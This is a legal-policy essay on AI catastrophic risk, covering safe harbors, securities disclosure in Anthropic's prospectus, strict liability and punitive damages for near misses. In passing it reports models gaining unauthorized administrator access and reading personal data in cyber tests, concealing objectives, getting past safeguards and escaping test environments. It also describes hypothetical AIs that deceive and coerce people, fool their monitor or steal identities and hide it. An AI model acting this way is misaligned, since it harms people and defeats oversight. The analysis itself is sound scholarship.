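One remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from liability, or from having certain evidence used against them, if they meet set conditions. Viscusi proposed one for corporate risk analyses in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), and argued that companies should value lives much more highly than they had. American law already has similar protections. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, for example, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, partly so that people won't put off fixing a dangerous staircase for fear of looking guilty.

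Congress went further for roads. It wanted states and counties to identify their most dangerous intersections, but local officials worried that accident victims would use the lists in court. A federal statute now bars the use of these records in lawsuits. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a case about a woman who died at an intersection in Washington State where the county had been seeking federal money for safety improvements. The Court read the protection narrowly, so it covers information that an agency compiles for the safety program but not reports that a sheriff collects for ordinary police work, even if they describe the same crashes.

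A similar distinction would work for AI. If a developer published an estimate of catastrophic risk and its reasons, the law could bar plaintiffs from using the estimate to prove recklessness or obtain punitive damages. Test results, incident reports and evidence of rejected precautions would remain admissible. Victims would lose little, since a percentage rarely shows what a company should have done differently. The public would learn more about what developers believe.

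The protection should be no broader than that. If it covered everything in a safety report, a company could disclose that its model helps novices make weapons, release the model, and keep the report from the jury. If it covered warnings without reasons, companies would add warnings about extinction to their press releases just to gain protection. It also shouldn't stop regulators from acting on an estimate, or investors from suing over one that the company didn't believe.

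Courts can also give companies less reason to stay silent about risks by judging them on what they should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker who developed a fatal illness from asbestos. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of experts, so they had to keep up with scientific research and test their own products. An AI developer under the same standard couldn't plead ignorance of a danger that OpenAI or Anthropic had described in a published safety report.

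Under Florida's consumer protection law, a violation is willful, and can carry a penalty of up to $10,000, if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Punitive damages, by contrast, generally depend on what the defendant was actually aware of, and a company that never looked for risks may have been aware of very little. Courts could close some of that gap by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court did so for patent infringement in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), but only for defendants who believed there was a high probability that a fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that merely neglected to test its model wouldn't meet that standard.

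Judging silent companies by an expert's knowledge is the better of the two remedies, because it takes no evidence away from victims. But it can't fully protect candid companies from punitive damages, so a narrow safe harbor for published estimates would still be useful. Both remedies would matter less if every developer had to publish its assessment of the risk, since a company could no longer gain an advantage in court by keeping quiet.

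## What a developer should disclose, and to whom

American law already requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their risks. Under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, the prospectus that investors can read before they buy must describe the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". But a prospectus is meant to warn investors that they might lose money, and the risk of a catastrophe falls mostly on people who own no shares.

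### What the law makes a company tell investors

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court explained how to apply this test to an event that may never happen. Basic had been in contact with Combustion Engineering about a merger since 1976, but publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board approved Combustion's offer, and investors who had sold for less after the first denial sued. The Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude together, so merger talks can be material long before a deal is certain.

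The Court set no fixed threshold, but a serious chance of an AI catastrophe would exceed any plausible threshold. Suppose the example developer had only a 1% chance of causing an accident that wiped out its $500 billion of assets. Its shareholders' expected loss would be $5 billion, which no sensible investor would ignore.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 enforces the duty by letting buyers sue if the company's registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one that was required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors, its underwriters and the officers who signed can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The State of AI, a news site, observed before Anthropic's filing that the company could discuss existential risk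 with little consequence until its officers had to sign a document about it.

Still, the law probably doesn't require a company to state a probability. Under Item 105, companies must describe what could go wrong, and they nearly always do so in words. Omitting Amodei's 10–25% estimate is also unlikely to be legally misleading, because courts ask whether a fact would significantly change the "total mix" of available information, and he has given the figure in widely reported interviews.

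Rules designed to help people choose investments are also least useful for the worst outcome, extinction. It would destroy every investment at once, so the risk of it gives nobody a reason to prefer shares in a supermarket chain to shares in Anthropic. Investors have more reason to care about a smaller disaster that bankrupts one developer, or about the laws that would follow it.

If a developer published a number, courts would treat it as an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a pharmacy company had said it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis, such as that it never asked a lawyer. A developer that published an estimate of 1% without asking its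 own safety staff could mislead in the same way. A developer that published an estimate of 10% and explained how it reached that number and who disagreed would be much safer legally.

In 1995 Congress gave companies extra protection from lawsuits over their forecasts, but excluded initial public offerings. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep its probability of catastrophe out of its first prospectus, but less reason to keep it out of later annual reports.

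### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

The most quoted sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing is also one of the vaguest. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that, according to the company, "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could endanger humanity if it lacks appropriate safeguards. The sentence gives no probability or date, and the rest of the filing appears to give no probability of catastrophe either. It also doesn't identify the people who are concerned. Readers need to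 know how senior they are, and at Anthropic they include the chief executive and the head of alignment science. Anthropic didn't say whether it agrees with them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is right about this sentence when he complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and played down the danger.

Other parts of the filing are more specific and more useful. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read a person's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. According to Nolan, it also warned that it may become worse at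 measuring its models' alignment because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter legally because a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that warning of a possible harm can mislead if the harm has already occurred. The case concerned Google, which discovered in 2018 that a software bug had exposed private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it warned that its models "could" escape a test environment after several had done so.

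According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the draft filing that Reuters reviewed in September omitted how much Anthropic spends on safety research, which readers would need to know to judge the company's caution. Anthropic had said separately that safety work received roughly 6% of its research computing power during one sample week in July. In the draft, it also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. Readers can learn more about Anthropic's priorities from these facts than from the sentence on existential risk.

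A developer can evidently revise a public account of its risks within days when the law gives it a reason to. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic amended its warnings on November 2 to add that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. Eight days later, it amended them again to say that it had met the threshold.

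Investors who read all this could do little except decline to buy. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects a majority of the board. An outside shareholder who wanted more caution would be outvoted. Few investors seem to have been put off, since CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

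### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May with about 38 pages of risk factors, though page counts are a poor measure of candor. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its warnings, which implies that SpaceX did not. Yet Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 20%. Investors in both companies face the same industry risk, so the difference in their warnings comes from what each company chose to write.

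OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* describes a June 2026 filing that only regulators could read. By September, the company had ruled out going public that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Companies may submit drafts to the SEC privately and publish them as little as 15 days before they start marketing the shares. These rules therefore let a developer wait until it is about to sell shares to the public before disclosing its risks, however dangerous its models are before then.

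### When a warning is not enough

Tort law's duty to warn protects people who own no shares. Under section 18 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a company can be negligent if it knows of a risk, has reason to know that the people exposed to it are unaware, and fails to give a warning that might have protected them. Under the same section, reasonable care may require further precautions even after an adequate warning, if the company can foresee that some risk will remain.

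Massachusetts' highest court applied this idea to a garbage truck in *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978). A worker had lost a foot to the panel that compacted the trash. The danger was obvious, but the court held that if a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury, a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by warning people. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips the $50 million precaution couldn't make up for it by speaking frankly about the risk in an interview.

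Two California cases show how much a warning's usefulness depends on who receives it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a particular young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim, which may include warning her. Four years later, the same court decided *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a violent teenager who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood, partly because a general warning would have done little to make families safer.

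State law gave the county immunity from suits over the release itself, but an AI developer has no such immunity. If a general warning about AI would be as useless as a warning to every parent in the neighborhood, the developer's main duty is to deal with the danger at its source.

Some audiences can act on a specific warning. A hospital that uses a model can restrict which files the model may open. A software company can fix a vulnerability that the model has found. A government can inspect the developer, order changes or prepare for an emergency. Most other people can only vote, complain or support a campaign, and they need to know what the developer believes to do so sensibly. The developer should therefore publish its estimate and the reasons for it, but share details that would help an attacker only in confidence, with officials and the organizations that can fix the problem.

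### Reporting to the people affected

Anthropic already has a formal obligation to consider outsiders because it is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to the cover of its amended filing, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of those its conduct materially affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's rules don't apply to it.

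At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must produce a statement on how it has promoted its purpose and the interests of those it affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives and standards, give factual information based on those standards, and assess whether the company succeeded. It could be a good place to discuss catastrophic risk, but the board chooses the standards, and the law requires the company to send the statement only to its stockholders. Stockholders who own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth can sue over how the company balances competing interests, but the people it endangers can't.

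Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, finds that Anthropic's disclosures under this law describe effort rather than results. He proposes that the company also file a "Public Risk Statement" on the harms its products could cause everyone else. To show what that might include, he compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. He finds some harms only in the register, such as an algorithm wrongly flagging a person in the Netherlands for fraud, and a Polish doctor's skills declining after too much reliance on AI. He wants Anthropic to report who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

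Chakravorti has the right audience in mind, but his method would need to include forecasts to cover catastrophe. A register built from investigations and court cases is good at finding past harms, but it could never include an extinction. A developer's statement about catastrophe would also need some penalty for dishonesty, comparable to section 11, or the company could write whatever reassured people most. Laws in some places now require developers to publish certain safety information, but they don't normally require a stated probability.

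### What an adequate disclosure would contain

To make its estimate useful, a developer should define the event and time horizon clearly enough that two readers would agree on whether the event had happened. It should also state the conditions it is assuming, because "10% if governments do nothing new" is a very different claim from "10% even if they act". If the estimate depends on several steps, such as someone building a superhuman AI and then losing control of it, the developer should give a probability for each, so that readers can see where they disagree.

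The method matters because a figure the chief executive made up during an interview deserves less weight than one that 20 specialists argued over. Readers also need to see the spread of opinion inside the company, without names if necessary. An average of 10% could mean that everyone says 10%, or that one person in ten is certain of disaster and the rest see no danger. Publishing the spread also makes it harder for management to use a reassuring average to hide the safety team's concern.

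The developer's own contribution to the risk is the most important part of the disclosure. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because it depends on which alternative the developer compares its plans with. The developer should compare them with the most cautious version it could realistically carry out, as well as with closing down.

Finally, the developer should say in advance what would change its mind. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against a track record, but a company can also forecast smaller events, such as how many times its models will escape a test environment within a year, and publish the results. If it expected one escape and there were 80, people would know to distrust its estimate of extinction risk too.

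The example developer has said only that there is a "10%" risk. Its full disclosure might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Event | AI, or people using it, kills everyone |
| Horizon | By the end of 2036 |
| Conditions | Governments add no major new rules. There is an 80% chance that some company builds AI that surpasses people at nearly all work. The risk is 12% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't |
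| Method | Twenty senior staff estimated each step anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. The figures are medians, and no tested theory supports them |
| Range of internal opinion | From 0.5% to 70%, with half the staff between 4% and 25%. The head of alignment says 30% |
| Own contribution | +0.1 percentage points, compared with delaying the next model by six months to improve containment; −0.2 points, compared with closing the company. Several staff think the second figure should be positive |
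| What would change the number | It would at least double if a model escaped and the company's monitors missed it for a day. It would halve if outside researchers could reliably find hidden goals that others had trained into a model as a test |

The two branches add up to the original 10% (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2%). A reader who thinks superhuman AI is only 40% likely by 2036 can change the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 and get 6%.

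The estimate of its own contribution to the risk would cause the developer the most trouble. A tenth of a percentage point is 8 million expected deaths, which the developer believes it could avoid by waiting six months. It might answer that the delay would cause more deaths by holding up medical research, but it would have to say so in public, which it could avoid if it disclosed only the overall 10%.

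### Objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's complaint about guesses that look like measurements also applies to this table, because calculating the median of twenty guesses doesn't turn them into evidence. Describing a risk in words has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's "catastrophic or existential risks" is at least as open to interpretation. A developer that can't defend any number should be free to publish a wide range, or only its reasons, as long as its executives don't then quote a precise figure on television.

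Others fear that frank estimates would cause panic. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant suggests that confused information is more dangerous. After two days of contradictory statements, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered about 3,500 people, but more than 100,000 left. For AI, fatalism seems a more likely reaction than flight, especially if a developer publishes a number without explaining what could lower it, so there is good reason to publish the conditions and possible precautions along with the percentage.

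The objection that disclosure helps rivals and criminals is stronger for some facts than others. A description of how a model got past a particular safeguard could help someone plan an attack, and news that a training method had worked could save a competitor months. A probability, a range of opinion and a comparison with a six-month delay would give either of them very little to use. A developer could also lose customers to a company that kept quiet, although Anthropic's record share sale suggests that this loss would be small. A rule that covered every frontier developer would prevent most of it.

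Boilerplate is the hardest problem. Companies rarely get into trouble for listing too many risks, so their lawyers list everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The SEC has tried to limit them by requiring a summary of no more than two pages when the risk factors exceed 15 pages, but this had little obvious effect on the length of Anthropic's list. Long lists can still be informative. A 2014 study by John Campbell and colleagues found that American companies facing greater risks wrote more about them. But readers can't easily tell new risks from text that lawyers copied from last year's filing.

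A short form with fixed entries would be harder to pad. If the developer had to publish it every quarter and explain each change, readers would easily notice a rise from 10% to 15%, or an estimate that stayed at 10% after a model had escaped.

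## Liability without fault, and damages for near misses

A developer could publish its risk estimates every quarter and still leave other people to bear the losses from a disaster. Strict liability would make the developer pay for those losses even if it had been careful, whereas negligence law would make it pay only if it had been careless.

### From a reservoir to section 20

In 1860 a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, had contractors build a reservoir. They came across some old mine shafts and didn't seal them. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. Rylands hadn't known about the shafts and hadn't been careless himself, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made him pay for the damage. It approved a lower court's rule that anyone who brings onto his land something "likely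 to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

American courts developed this into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of someone blasting with dynamite, who has to compensate a neighbor hit by the rubble even after taking reasonable precautions. The American Law Institute's second Restatement, in 1977, gave judges a list of factors to consider. As Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, sets out, they included the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could eliminate it, and how common the activity was. The third Restatement reduced the test to two conditions, which Lewis & Clark Law School reprints from section 20. An activity is abnormally dangerous if

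1. it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
2. it is not in common use.

The older list also counted an activity's value to the community in its favor. Simmons (2009) notes that the third Restatement explicitly rejects that factor, so under section 20 a developer couldn't avoid strict liability by showing that its AI cures diseases. But many state courts still use the older list.

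Judges apply strict liability sparingly under either version. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a tank car in a railroad yard near Chicago, and the railroad sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability. He reasoned that the chemical was dangerous but careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. The Illinois Courts' model jury instructions cite this case and another in which a court refused to treat the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, as abnormally dangerous.

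### Has a worried developer conceded the first condition?

A developer that says it can't reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level seems to be describing an abnormally dangerous activity. According to the comments on section 20, a fairly unlikely risk can still be highly significant if the possible harm is enormous, so a 10% chance of extinction would easily qualify.

But section 20 concerns the risk that would remain if *everyone* took reasonable care, including rivals and users. Dario Amodei's 10–25%, for example, covers misuse and the conduct of other companies and countries. Suppose that careless rivals and criminals account for 7 of the example developer's 10 percentage points. The remaining 3 would still be a huge risk, but the developer's public statement wouldn't be enough to prove it, so a plaintiff would need a breakdown of the estimate.

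Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence comes closer to a concession, because it describes a danger that care can't currently remove. Anthropic could answer that superintelligence didn't hurt the plaintiff. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the victim has to prove negligence. Similarly, a fear that future AI will escape human control wouldn't justify strict liability for a chatbot's bad medical advice. That fear would be much more relevant if a model had copied itself out of a laboratory and attacked a power grid.

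The developer could also argue that reasonable care includes not releasing a model it can't control, so careful companies would never create the remaining risk. This fits Ramakrishnan's view that releasing a model can itself be negligent. The defense is risky, though, because a jury could apply the same standard to the developer's own releases.

The second condition is no easier to settle. Gabriel Weil argues that training frontier models isn't in common use because so few companies can afford the computing power, though he admits that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a substantial change in the law. But the comments on section 20 treat gas mains and electric wires as in common use even if a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings. A judge could say the same of AI products. Weil's best reply is that training a frontier model is a different activity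 from using one, just as making dynamite is different from working in a building on a site where someone once blasted rock.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, would drop the second condition. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), he argues that excluding dangerous activities from strict liability just because many people engage in them gives up valuable chances to reduce accidents. If he is right, AI doesn't become a worse candidate for strict liability as more companies learn to build it.

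### Should developers pay without fault?

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it covers decisions that courts tend to ignore in negligence cases. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been safer for other people. An AI company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to go beyond established safety practices.

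He also argues that liability can work even when people disagree about the risk. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, but a company under strict liability pays according to the harm it causes. A company that sincerely puts the risk at 0.1% should expect to pay little, so it should not object much to the rule. Strict liability is therefore an attractive answer to the wide spread of stated probabilities, provided the company can pay for the harm.

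Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that a developer can't charge for all the benefits its model provides. Suppose a model teaches a novice to program, and the novice later uses that skill to steal from someone's crypto wallet. The developer would have to compensate the victim, even though it receives only a fraction of the benefit from teaching all the honest students. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about medication doses, it might make its model refuse to discuss doses, which would hurt many more people than it protected.

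Weil and Shavell would preserve those benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help in a case like this, because the developer would still lose money each time its model answered a risky question. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would change that, and governments are unlikely to manage one well.

Ramakrishnan's objection is convincing for everyday harms but less convincing for harms from an ability such as designing a new pathogen, because strict liability could be limited to that ability. He has two replies. First, courts generally don't hold sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, strictly liable when the danger comes from misuse. Second, it would be hard to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but a model that only finds flaws in sophisticated software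 might help defenders more than attackers. A legislature could solve the first problem by statute and reduce the second by naming a few abilities, but this would leave most other harms to negligence law.

### When a company can't pay

Strict liability fails as a deterrent if the harm is much larger than the company's assets. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) begins with someone who has assets of $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. The most he can lose is $30,000, so he acts as if the accident would do only that much damage. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm, and spend too little on its safety.

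If *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

A company whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* instead minimizes, in simplified form,

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*

Suppose the example developer adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The expected harm is 1% of $8 quadrillion, or $80 trillion. But even if a court survived to collect damages, the developer's expected loss would be at most 1% of its $500 billion in assets, or $5 billion. A precaution that halved the added risk would prevent $40 trillion of expected harm but reduce the developer's expected loss by only $2.5 billion. If the precaution cost $4 billion, a developer that cared only about money wouldn't take it.

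Negligence law does slightly better here. If a court would require the $4 billion precaution, the company escapes all liability by taking it, so it avoids an expected loss of $5 billion instead of $2.5 billion, and the precaution is worth buying. This is why Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence. Negligence has no advantage if the precaution costs $10 billion, because the company would reject it under either rule.

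The prospect of insolvency also makes a company indifferent to how far damages exceed what it can pay. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might help the developer persuade a jury that it had been careful.

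### Paying for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil tries to address the problem of insolvency by charging companies before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes punitive damages for near misses, incidents that cause limited harm but reveal a risk of far greater harm. The company would compensate the victims as usual and also pay for the catastrophic risk it had taken.

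Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and deceives the weaker AI meant to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A system that deceptive might instead have waited for a chance to do something much worse. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm was $2 billion. That amount is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

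The general formula, from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the punitive damages *S* that one plaintiff should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected harm that the company could never pay for, such as the probability of extinction multiplied by its cost.
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensation for actual harm, and *C*ₜ is the total harm of that payable kind that the company could expect to cause.
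- *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, it is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure over all the payable harms.

In the clinical trial, each plaintiff suffered 1% of the total harm and has the same connection to the larger risk, so *S* is $2 billion × 0.01 × 1, or $20 million. The last factor is meant to stop companies from preventing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. A patient whose injury had a fifth of the average connection to the catastrophic risk would receive $4 million.

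If the example developer expects ten near misses, all equally serious and equally connected to the risk of extinction, the formula divides the expected harm by ten.

| Own contribution to extinction risk | Expected harm | Punitive award per near miss | Effect on a company with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion | $0.8 billion | It can pay all ten |
| 1 in 16,000 | $500 billion | $50 billion | The tenth award takes its last dollar |
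| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | $80 billion | The seventh award bankrupts it |
| 1 in 100 (one percentage point) | $80 trillion | $8 trillion | The first award is 16 times its assets |

If the developer contributed one percentage point of risk, it could expect to lose everything at its first near miss, which is a much stronger deterrent than an expected loss of $5 billion. To stay solvent through all ten near misses, it would have to cut its contribution by a factor of 160. For a company that contributes this much risk, Weil's proposal would work almost like a ban, except that it would take effect only after somebody had been hurt.

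The judgment-proof problem arises here too. If the company halved its contribution to the risk, to half a percentage point, each award would fall to $4 trillion. The company couldn't pay that either, so it would gain nothing from the improvement. Weil would therefore require insurance as well, so that companies start paying for the risk before any accident.

### How the stated probability would enter the calculation

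Juries would have to decide what a reasonable person would have estimated *N* to be when the company trained or deployed the model, given what the company knew or should have known. The company's own estimate would be obvious evidence. If it had published an estimate that it was adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, the jury would have a starting figure of $8 trillion. The jury would have much less to work with if the company had stated only a 10% risk from the whole industry. Companies would therefore have another reason not to publish their own contribution to the risk, which is the most useful number.

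A safe harbor for published estimates would reduce this problem, and Weil's method doesn't depend on such estimates. He suggests testing a model for particular routes to catastrophe, then estimating the chance that it could follow each one and the chance that it would if it could. If a model had a 10% chance of being able to build a biological weapon without help, and a 0.1% chance of doing so if it could, that route would carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum for the total, because there may be routes nobody has thought of.

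The attack on Hugging Face resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, because better containment would probably have reduced both the limited damage it did and the chance of something much worse. But a jury would still have to decide whether the test carried a catastrophic risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and the total punitive damages would be a hundred times larger in the first case.

### Constitutional limits

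American courts couldn't award these sums today. Weil wants them to be available even without the recklessness that punitive damages normally require. State courts or legislatures could change that rule, but not the limits the U.S. Supreme Court has derived from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected a $2 million punitive award to a man who had unknowingly bought a repainted car as new, because his actual loss was only $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. If each of the example developer's ten near misses caused $10 million of harm, a punitive award of $80 billion for each would be 8,000 times the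 compensation. If punitive awards were limited to nine times the compensation, the company would pay $900 million in punitive damages for all ten, about a tenth of 1% of the $800 billion in expected harm.

The Court has occasionally allowed more. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Weil's awards also depend on harm that could have happened, but they count harm to people outside the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit, and it described the potential harm in cases like *TXO* as harm to the plaintiff. At $1 million a life, a single plaintiff's share of a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction is $100.

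Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples and argues that his proposed awards serve an accepted purpose of punitive damages, deterring conduct that compensation alone would not deter. The argument is reasonable as economics, but *Williams* is a serious obstacle because nearly all the risk falls on people who are not parties to the lawsuit. A legislature would probably do better to create a civil penalty for near misses, payable to the government. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but a penalty would at least avoid the rule in *Williams*. It would also prevent a few injured people from collecting billions of dollars for a risk that everyone had faced. Weil has suggested putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund for similar reasons.

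### Critics and replies

The most obvious criticism is that nobody can estimate *N*. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how a particular system failed. This reply is only partly convincing. A regulator can require better containment once it decides that the benefit probably exceeds the cost, but a jury applying Weil's formula needs a specific number, and the award is proportional to that number.

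Another criticism is that companies would work hard to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. They might, for example, train a model to behave well in the small cases that end up in court. In a discussion of his post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says the formula should therefore give heavy weight to how closely the injury is connected to the larger risk. But that connection may be even harder to measure than the risk itself.

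Weil concedes that his proposal fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning. This could happen if an AI hid its intentions until it was powerful enough to succeed, which is one of safety researchers' main fears. If the example developer expected only a one-in-ten chance of a single near miss, the award would have to be ten times the expected harm to deter it equally. For a contribution of 1 in 10,000, the award would be $8 trillion, which the company couldn't pay.

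In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that courts couldn't hold one company responsible for pushing its rivals into a race. If a developer releases a model that helps competitors catch up, and another developer then cuts its safety testing to stay ahead, only the second could plausibly be liable for a resulting accident. Liability would therefore not cover part of the first developer's contribution to the risk.

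### Where the legislation stands

The largest change in liability law is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and caused their injury, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Countries can also no longer cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by the same defect.

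A company can still defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may remove this defense for some products. A company would find it hard to use this defense for a danger that its own researchers had described. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and it wouldn't cover a model that escaped during testing before the company put it on the market. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped people harmed by AI prove negligence.

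American legislators have proposed narrower changes. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules similar to product liability. California's Assembly Bill 316 already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, though it doesn't remove the need to prove fault.

Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, goes further. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI to start a profitable business, and the AI steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The developer would have to pay if a person who did the same would be liable, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the AI intended or could have foreseen it. This is a limited form of strict liability. It would not apply to Ramakrishnan's example of the programming student, because there the human commits the wrong.

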